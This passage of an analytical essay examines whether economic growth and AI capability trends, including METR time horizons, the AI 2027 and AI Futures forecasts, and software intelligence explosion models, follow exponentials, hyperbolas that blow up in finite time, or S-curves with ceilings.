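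Roodman points out that the sum, taken literally, implies that the growth that led to industry must already have been under way among our ape-like ancestors, at a level too small to measure. A part of the sum that doubles every 20 years would have doubled 100,000 times in two million years. It is more sensible to treat the sum as a description of the record, with new kinds of growth beginning when people invented farming and industry.

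Hanson extrapolated the sequence and suggested that the next period might have a doubling time measured in days. This forecast is based on only two earlier transitions, and it does not rule out a blow-up. If every period lasted eight doublings and grew a hundred times as fast as the one before, a period of 160 years would be followed by one of 1.6 years and then one of 6 days. These lengths add up to a finite total, so an endless sequence would satisfy Ord's Zeno condition.

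Hanson's data do not clearly favour his description of growth as a few exponentials joined together, because a hyperbola with large disturbances can look much the same. According to Johansen and Sornette, he also plotted output against the time left until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and found a reasonably straight line with waves at the transitions.

### The trouble with ancient data

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, criticised the ancient data behind such arguments. Roodman's own account of his sources gives plenty of reason for concern. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures he and Kremer both used, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence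 that the estimates are accurate. For the period before 500,000 BCE, Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people. Roodman multiplied the land area by the population density in the source of that estimate and got 9.65 million.

Estimates of output are more uncertain still, because they also require estimates of income per person. For the years before 1500, Roodman had income figures for only a few dates, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In his series, incomes therefore fall slightly after the Black Death, although historians think incomes in Europe rose.

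To check whether such errors matter, he lowered all the early figures, cutting the oldest to about a third of their original value, and the median blow-up date moved only to 2050. Raising them, the oldest to almost three times their original value, moved it only to 2043. This is good evidence that a general over- or underestimate would not change the result much. But the test does not address the dispute over whether growth really rose smoothly, because moving all the figures in the same direction preserves the smooth rise from one to the next.

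### Telling steady acceleration from jumps

The clearest difference should appear within the farming era. The growth rate should have risen between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE if it increases steadily with the size of the economy, but stayed roughly constant if history consists of a few jumps. Existing data can hardly settle this. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 75% either way for world population in the year 1. Even with a perfect figure for the year 1000, the average growth rate over that millennium would be uncertain by almost 0.2 percentage points, while the population in Yakovenko's earliest period grew by only about 0.04% a year.

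The Americas and Eurasia developed with little contact until 1492, so they could provide independent tests. If acceleration was steady, growth should have risen with size in each region. But Roodman found estimates for the Americas at only seven dates before European contact, too few to fit his model. Better archaeological evidence on population could help more than another fit to the world totals.

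The pattern of forecast errors is more informative. Random shocks around a smooth law should produce both overestimates and underestimates, without long runs of either, whereas a jump should produce a series of underestimates until the model is fitted to enough data from after the jump. Roodman's results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 look like a jump, and so does the break that Yakovenko found in population around 1700. The low results since 1990 would be expected if growth had then settled at a new rate.

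Steady acceleration requires the growth rate to rise over the coming decades as output increases, so each further decade at about 3% would be evidence against it. Such a decade would be little evidence for or against Hanson's view, which allows a long period of steady growth before a sudden change. If growth did jump, Hanson's view would be supported if it then levelled off at a new constant rate, and steady acceleration would be supported if it kept rising with output.

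## Accelerating curves in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI also have to decide whether growth is accelerating steadily or has jumped to a new rate, and they have only a few years of data. Many extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives the systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour. Its 80% horizon is typically about a fifth as long. METR's first report, which Lifland and Jurkovic summarise in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

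### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the total is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the one before, the total is 4/0.05, or 80 months. The table gives the months needed for the horizon to grow by various factors.

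| Doublings | Growth in horizon | Constant doubling time | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| 20 | a million-fold | 80 | 51 | 35 |
| 30 | a billion-fold | 120 | 63 | 38 |
| no limit | infinite | never | 80 | 40 |

After ten doublings, the two accelerating curves are only six months apart, but their blow-up dates differ by more than three years.

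These curves are hyperbolas. Under the power law dA/dt = kA^p, the doubling time is proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, p ≈ 1.15, and if it takes 5% less, p ≈ 1.07. Because both values are close to 1, the small difference between them moves the blow-up date a lot. A minimum generation time would still prevent AI progress from following either curve to infinity.

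### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its timelines forecast, by Lifland and Jurkovic, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do the same coding work as the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

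The simpler of their two methods extrapolates the 80% time horizon. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Nikola Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

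They disagreed much more about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. The next table shows how many months after March 2025 their central curves reach each level.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 73 | 37 |
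| infinite | never | 45 |

An 80-fold difference in the time horizon required for a superhuman coder moves the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than 8 months on the accelerating one. The accelerating curve passes every candidate horizon before the end of 2028, so a forecaster who accepts it hardly needs to know which one is right.

The full model also added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated. Lifland's median from this method was 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, had a median of 2030.

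Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for giving so much weight to acceleration, though neither supports 10% in particular. The doubling time in METR's data since 2024 was about 3.5 months, half the long-run figure, although they noted that there were few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day projects.

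### titotal's criticisms and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding errors, but the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticisms.

titotal pointed out that the blow-up date does not depend on the present time horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The AI Futures Project replied that a shorter starting horizon should go with a longer doubling time, since on this theory doublings get easier as systems become more capable. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Following the curve back that far gives a doubling time of about 16 years and puts the blow-up more than 160 years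 away. This is a good answer, but it leaves the forecast resting heavily on the present doubling time, which they knew only to within a factor of about two either way.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable constants. They matched the record about equally well, but one was infinite by 2030 and the other, a super-exponential curve without a blow-up, had reached only a few months. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the past equally well. They did not think the recent speed-up was strong evidence for their curve and relied mainly on conceptual arguments.

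A third criticism was that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards. Much of the poor fit came from a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, progress at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the error made the median date about nine months later.

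Without any speed-up from AI research, the curve with shrinking doubling times fits the past reasonably well. It gives an average doubling time of 7.9 months over the six years before March 2025, compared with METR's figure of 7.5 months for the 80% horizon. Lifland and his colleagues also found that the curve fit much better after they corrected the error, but they called the improvement luck because they had not checked the fit before publishing.

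This and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland's estimate of the chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. He nevertheless concluded that he should have given accelerating horizons more than 45%.

### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

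METR's researchers had already argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long, then its 80% horizon is infinite. If such a system arrives at some finite date, the horizon must grow faster than any exponential before then.

The AI Futures Project largely agrees, as long as the horizon measures AI against people. An AI then has an infinite horizon if it matches people on tasks of every length, even if it cannot solve every conceivable problem. The project also requires it to work as quickly as people would, with a proportionate share of computing power. Its success rate could still fall as tasks get longer, provided it levels off above 80%. If the rate fell below 80%, the horizon would be finite but might be extremely long. The project considers this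 possible but less likely.

It also argues that longer projects depend more on general skills. Extending a horizon from one minute to two depends largely on specialised knowledge, which varies from task to task, whereas extending it from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills are useful in almost any long project, so an AI that improves at them might improve at many long tasks at once.

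Both arguments concern very long horizons, and neither shows that doublings are already getting shorter. A horizon could double every four months for years and then rise steeply just before AI matches people on tasks of every length. Lifland and his colleagues concede that this is conceivable, though they expect the acceleration to become noticeable earlier. Lifland guesses it will become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. His estimates of how hard it is to extend different horizons imply that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last between hours and weeks, but 30% less between weeks and years. These estimates imply that a constant 10% reduction assumes too much acceleration at short horizons compared with long ones.

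### An infinity that comes from the measure

An infinite horizon may also be a smaller achievement than it sounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, his earlier example of a measure that becomes infinite when reliability merely reaches 100%. For example, if an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, at a rate of 0.1 per hour of human working time, and this rate falls by 0.01 every month, the rate reaches zero after ten months and the horizon becomes infinite.

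| Month | Mistakes per hour | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 7 hours |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 14 hours |
| 9 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola, while the success rate on one-hour tasks rises by less than ten percentage points and the mistake rate falls in a straight line. If the mistake rate halved every four months instead, the horizon would double every four months and stay finite. With the straight-line fall, the horizon becomes infinite in month 10 because the mistake rate reaches exactly zero, which is physically possible but hard to achieve in practice.

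An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, however long. Ord notes that it might still learn poorly from experience, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity. Another AI could also be much more capable, solving harder problems with less computing power. He doubts that a rising horizon would by itself cause a blow-up, because it measures how long a system can work reliably rather than how fast it works.

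Changing the measure does not always remove an infinity. Chess ratings rise roughly in a straight line as programs improve, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, because the rating is a logarithmic measure of those odds. Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if the odds reached infinity at a certain date, the rating would too. Removing the infinity requires a measure that stays finite, such as the percentage of correct answers.

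### What the AI Futures Model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the AI 2027 models in December 2025. It still extrapolates METR's horizon, and in its central case the horizon still reaches infinity in finite time. But the horizon now depends on effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rather than on the date. On the project's median estimate, each doubling of the horizon takes an 8% smaller increase in effective compute than the last, measured in factors of ten.

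Under this rule, the horizon becomes infinite at a certain amount of effective compute, and the date depends on how fast compute grows and algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, a first doubling of the horizon that takes 4 months requires effective compute to grow by a third of an order of magnitude. All the doublings together require 4.2 orders of magnitude, so the horizon reaches infinity in a little over four years. If effective compute grew only about threefold a year, it would take more than eight years.

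With median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model, using the accelerating curve, predicted January 2027. The forecast moved by about five years even though the horizon still follows an accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to AI contributing less to research before full automation in the new model, partly because the old model neglected the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It attributes about a year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments.

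Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, tested how much the shape of the curve matters. With his settings, replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential delays the predicted full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But if the exponential doubles about every four months, matching the faster recent trend, the predicted date is 2030. The current doubling time therefore affects forecasts of this milestone about as much as whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

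### METR's latest measurements

In December 2025 Kokotajlo also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. It might then be impossible to tell whether horizons were growing exponentially or heading to infinity in finite time. METR's tasks at the time took humans at most 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR warned against using them to estimate longer horizons.

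On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

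Measuring long horizons now depends more on estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks. If those estimates are too high for the longest tasks, the horizon will look too long and its growth too fast. The longer tasks extend the range of the measurements but do not remove the problem that worried Kokotajlo.

The update also included work that requires judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. This method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. This supports Ord's warning that a horizon could become very long on one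 kind of task while other abilities lag.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's chart and the AI 2027 curve both greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using data on work inside OpenAI, he finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real assignments are better evidence about usefulness than test tasks that a computer can score. But four months of data are weak evidence about the long-run growth rate, because METR's trend, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, predicts little more than one doubling in that period. The gap between AI's performance on test tasks and on real work is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts that treat a certain METR horizon as the point at which AI can replace researchers.

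### A single step or steady acceleration?

Doubling times since 2024 have been about half as long as the average since 2019. If they were getting steadily shorter, they should have kept shrinking after early 2025. Suppose the doubling time was 3.5 months in March 2025, as METR's data since 2024 indicated, and each doubling then took 10% less time than the last. By November 2026 the horizon would have doubled eight times, or once every 2.5 months on average, and the latest doubling time would be 1.5 months. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, almost the same as in early 2025.

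With the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the result is less clear. Their accelerating curve gives 5.6 doublings over the same 20 months, an average of 3.6 months each. This matches the reported figure exactly, but so does a steady doubling time of 3.6 months. The two curves would differ by a factor of about 7 a year later, so continued measurements could distinguish them fairly soon.

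A single speed-up around 2024 seems to explain METR's series best so far, partly because it has a plausible cause. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo points out that AI companies began scaling up reinforcement learning a lot in 2024. They can't keep increasing it at that pace once it takes up most of the computing power for training, so he expected growth to slow again. He also noted that progress sped up on other tests, where nobody had predicted a rise to infinity. He still considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the beginning of such a rise. METR's latest figure does not show the slowdown he expected.

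The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second measure of AI progress, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The AI Futures Project treats linear growth on this index as equivalent to exponential growth in time horizons, so an upward bend would correspond to shorter doubling times.

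METR studied the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi grants that, for publicly released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out.

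They are evidence against a single jump in level, but the faster progress could still be a step to a new constant rate. Comparing two periods cannot show whether the rate will rise again. Together, the speed-ups in 2024 and after October 2025 would look more like steady acceleration than either does alone. But the first was measured in time horizons and the second with an index of one company's models, including unreleased ones, while METR's November update covers public models. The shape of the trend is therefore more uncertain than it would seem from time horizons alone.

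### When AI improves its own software

A forecaster can also start from the process that would cause acceleration. If AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient, each improvement lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research. Economists summarise these returns in a parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

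In the research model from earlier sections, efficiency A grows at a proportional rate that varies as L^λ/A^β, where L is research labour, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that labour doubles at regular intervals. A settles into steady growth when the extra labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, so that

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A).

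Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour, and since cumulative effort is doubling at the same pace, r = λ/β. The growth exponent given earlier, for AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, can then be written in terms of r:

p = 1 + λ − β = 1 + β(r − 1).

So p is above 1 exactly when r is. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and p is 0.85, so each doubling takes 11% longer than the last and the curve does not reach infinity in finite time.

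Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this kind of feedback in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Ord, they consider the possibility that each AI system speeds up the training of the next, much as in Solomonoff's example, but do not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. Their conclusion that software progress might accelerate for a time therefore does not depend on growth becoming infinite.

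Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). According to the AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on past trends in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and adjusted the result upwards because research also makes systems more capable with the same computing power. The project objects that they convert all gains into an equivalent number of extra workers. It prefers to model research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. This seems reasonable, because better judgment about experiments may be worth more than additional researchers with the same judgment, but research taste is harder to measure than efficiency.

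### Estimates of the returns

The AI 2027 forecast of progress after the superhuman coder also used r. Its modellers crudely estimated r from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next. With their median settings, each doubling of AI's "uplift", the factor by which it speeds up research, took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Uplift therefore had a growth exponent of 1.5 and would reach infinity after a little over three times the length of the first doubling.

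For the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project combined three quantities: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. To isolate the feedback from research taste, the project assumed that AI had fully automated research and that computing power and coding ability stayed the same. In the median case, each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last, which gives an exponent of 0.74, so the curve doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

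The range around this median is very wide. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. Among the simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink faster than the AI 2027 median. At least in this model, a forecaster who expects automation soon should therefore give a higher probability to rapid acceleration afterwards.

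These percentages measure the modellers' uncertainty and are weak evidence of how often real feedback loops blow up. The central estimate crossed the threshold within eight months, mostly because the modellers changed their estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. They based the new estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other tasks, which may be a poor guide to research. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model this stage mattered more, for the time being, than evidence about the parameters.

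An exponent below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either. The calculation leaves out growth in computing power and further gains in coding, which the full model includes. It also leaves out the limits of intelligence, which the modellers expect to slow progress somewhat. With all of these included, some simulations go from the automation of research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stops until more computing power becomes available.

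### How strong is the feedback now?

METR's study of Anthropic provides some of the first evidence about the loop in operation. Zvi reports that METR attributed most of the faster progress since October 2025 to AI doing AI research, and that it found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that bears most directly on r.

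The result still surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he lists bottlenecks, mistaken estimates and a deliberate halt among the things that could prevent it.

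If METR is right about the cause, a doubled rate of progress shows that the feedback exists, but not that r is above 1. AI could speed up research once, and progress would then continue at twice the old rate without accelerating further.

A sensible test would be to compare how long uplift takes to go from 1 to 2 with how long it takes to go from 2 to 4. This requires much more precise measurements than METR's. Even if AI had caused all of the change, a range of 1.3 to 3 means that uplift has doubled between 0.4 and 1.6 times. A blow-up also requires generation times to shrink, so Ord recommends tracking them and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training.

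## What a ceiling changes in an accelerating curve

Most people who fit accelerating curves to AI or the world economy expect some limit to slow the growth before it becomes infinite. The simplest way to represent a limit is to multiply the growth law by a factor that falls to zero at a ceiling K. The hyperbola's law then becomes

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K).

While A is far below K, the factor is close to 1 and A follows the ordinary squared law. At half the ceiling, A grows half as fast as it would without one, and at the ceiling it stops growing.

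### Different ceilings, almost the same date

The curves in this table all start at 1.

| Time t | No ceiling | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.6 | 70 |
| 10 | infinite | 4.8 | 184 |
| 10.1 | none | 4.9 | 984 |
| 15 | none | 9.8 | 1,000 |

The curve with the low ceiling reaches half of it at t = 10.2, and the curve with the high ceiling does so at t = 10.05. Adding up the time that A spends at each size, as in the integral test, gives the general formula

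t = 10 × (1 − 2/K + log(K − 1)/K).

For any ceiling of 10 or more, the halfway date falls between 10 and 10.5, close to when the uncapped curve blows up. A low ceiling slows early growth, but A has less far to rise, while a high ceiling matters only near the end, when A is growing so fast that even a large rise takes little time.

The ceiling has a much larger effect on the speed of the change. The proportional growth rate, 0.1A(1 − A/K), peaks at K/40 when A is half the ceiling. The peak is 0.25 for K = 10 and 25 for K = 1,000. If t is in years, A would double in 2.8 years at the first rate and in ten days at the second. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 13 years in the first case and about seven weeks in the second. With the low ceiling, people living through year 10 would notice little unusual about it.

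When growth is exponential, a higher ceiling delays the midpoint but does not make growth more sudden. A logistic curve that starts at 1 and initially grows at about 10% reaches half of a ceiling of 10 at t = 22, and half of a ceiling of 1,000 at t = 69, but its growth rate never exceeds 10%. When growth is hyperbolic, a higher ceiling makes the change larger and more sudden but barely moves its date.

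### Why early data rarely reveal the ceiling

When A is at 1% of its ceiling, the capped law gives a growth rate only 1% below the uncapped rate. With K = 1,000, A reaches this level at t = 9.02, about 90% of the way to the midpoint in time. A forecaster would need extremely good data to notice the difference. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 10% below the uncapped rate, which might be noticeable, but A reaches that level at t = 9.95, only a tenth of a time unit before the midpoint.

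Estimating the growth exponent doesn't help much in detecting a ceiling. Without a ceiling, a 1% increase in A raises the speed of growth by 2%. With one, the same increase raises it by 1.99% when A is at 1% of the ceiling, and by 1.89% when A is at 10%. At 10%, the apparent exponent has fallen by 0.11, which is no more than the standard error of the estimate from Kremer's population data. At half the ceiling, the apparent exponent is 1, so growth briefly looks exponential.

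Nobody knows in advance how suddenly a ceiling will take effect. The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the growth rate in the 1960 population law by 1 − (N/M)^μ, where N is the population and M is the largest population the world can support. When the population is half of M, growth is 50% slower than it would be without the ceiling if μ is 1, but only 6% slower if μ is 4. The post reports that several choices of the constants fit the population data reasonably well, even though the data include decades of slowing growth.

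The growth rate is a stricter test than population size. Under the squared law with μ = 1, the growth rate should peak when the population reaches half its ceiling. It actually peaked in about 1963, at 3.2 billion people, which implies a ceiling of 6.4 billion, a level the population passed in about 2004. Smaller values of μ allow a higher ceiling, but never above 8.7 billion, which the population is on course to pass in the early 2030s. A fixed ceiling therefore explains the slowdown less well than the fall in family size does.

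### An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data on time horizons support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. The paper fits a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where its slope stops increasing, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had also tried an S-curve and reported an inflection point far in the future.

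The two analyses probably disagree because they measure error differently. METR's main analysis fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. On that measure, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, while a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds barely affects the fit. Their fit therefore depends mainly on the last few models, whose horizons had risen in roughly a straight line for a year, like the middle of an S-curve.

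The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, and METR's exponential had one of 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its exponential to minimise that error. They tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

The second model treats capability as the product of two parts, the base model and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Reasoning is the ability to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI began to train explicitly with its o1 model in 2024. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

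When Ge and colleagues gave both parts exponential growth instead, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, and they took this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. I don't find this convincing, because the exponential version can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if reasoning contributes next to nothing, and that curve has an error of only 340. The error was so high at least partly because they fitted the exponential version to success on individual tasks and then judged it by its errors in horizons.

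They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. In their conclusion they go further and say that the increase is "not exponential" but levelling off or possibly linear.

Later models have exceeded both curves. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. Models released around the simple S-curve's inflection, in June 2025, had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so its ceiling is three to four hours. On a rough calculation, the two-part model reached about six hours in July 2026 and could at most double after that. By November 2026, the best systems reportedly managed a working week, or about 40 hours, and METR's new tasks seem unlikely to account for so large a gap.

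The failure of these curves shows how easily one can fit a ceiling that isn't there. It does not refute the paper's main point, that the data up to November 2025 could not rule out a plateau. In the two-part model, continued exponential growth requires another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues write that we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field.

### Modis's case that every exponential is an S-curve

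The physicist Theodore Modis has long made a more general version of this argument. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every exponential that represents a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he also tries to calculate how much growth is left once an exponential starts to look explosive.

When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks people can tell the two apart from then on. A process that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. He argues that it can't have much more, because growth that has achieved less than about a tenth of its potential cannot seriously affect society. In his examples, growth began to look explosive at 7% of the ceiling for oil production in the United States, 8% for world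 population and 12.5% for the number of transistors on a chip. He concludes that at most a 14-fold increase remains, and that this would not be alarming.

The first part is arithmetic, apart from the judgment that 15% is enough to notice. The second part is a generalisation from a few cases, and his own example of transistors contradicts it. Processors with about a million transistors were already changing office work in the early 1990s, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021.

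Fitted ceilings have a mixed record as forecasts. Modis had one clear success. At a time when many people feared a catastrophe, his fit to data up to 1988 predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States in the 1990s, and it did. But he also expected the number of transistors per processor to rise by at most a factor of eight from its 2012 level, to about 25 billion. For internet use, he put the ceiling at 72% of the population in the United States, not much above 67% in the European Union and 33% elsewhere, at least until a new wave of growth began. More than 90% of people in the United States and the European Union now use the internet, as do more than two-thirds of people worldwide.

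Modis also reports how uncertain such ceilings are. World population from 1900 to 2009 follows an S-curve that is already flattening. When he instead fitted an S-curve to data from the year 0 to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached by about 2700. He puts the uncertainty at up to 75% either way and says such distant forecasts are closer to fiction than to science. Like the margin in the 1960 forecast, the 75% range leaves out the chance that the curve has the wrong shape.

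Modis's best evidence against a blow-up comes from a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all of them are equally important, so shorter intervals mean faster change. In one of his two fits, the change per milestone grows by a constant factor. He calls this exponential, but it makes each interval about half as long as the one before, so the curve blows up in finite time. This fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinitely many by about 2022. His other fit, a logistic curve, put the 29th milestone in 2033. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) still had no 29th milestone.

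Modern AI could count as a milestone, but adding it would not make the data fit a curve that required infinitely many. The test provides less evidence about whether the logistic fit is right. Modis admits that parts of his data are weak, including one timeline of his own guesses, and that milestones may cluster near the present simply because people remember recent events better.

### When a new S-curve follows the old one

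Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil describes the history of computing as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technological paradigm. When vacuum tubes reached their limits, for example, transistors took over and the price of computing kept falling. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

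American oil production shows how new methods can raise a ceiling that was based on what older methods could produce. Modis used total production since 1859 as a textbook example of an S-curve. The total looked exponential until 1951 and later began to flatten, which implied that yearly output would keep falling. But drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 yearly output passed its 1970 peak.

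Modis knows that S-curves follow one another, but he replies that periods of slow growth separate them and that the whole series lies along a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the construction of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. He expected the internet to grow slowly for about a decade before the next wave, but the number of users more than doubled between 2010 and 2020.

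A series of S-curves can produce any of the shapes in this debate, depending on the size and duration of each curve. If each one multiplies some quantity by ten and takes ten years, the long-run growth is exponential. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, the quantity reaches infinity within 20 years. If the first adds 100 units, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, the total never passes 200. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* calls the second pattern "logistic escalation", a sequence of ever shorter and steeper S-curves that culminates in a singularity.

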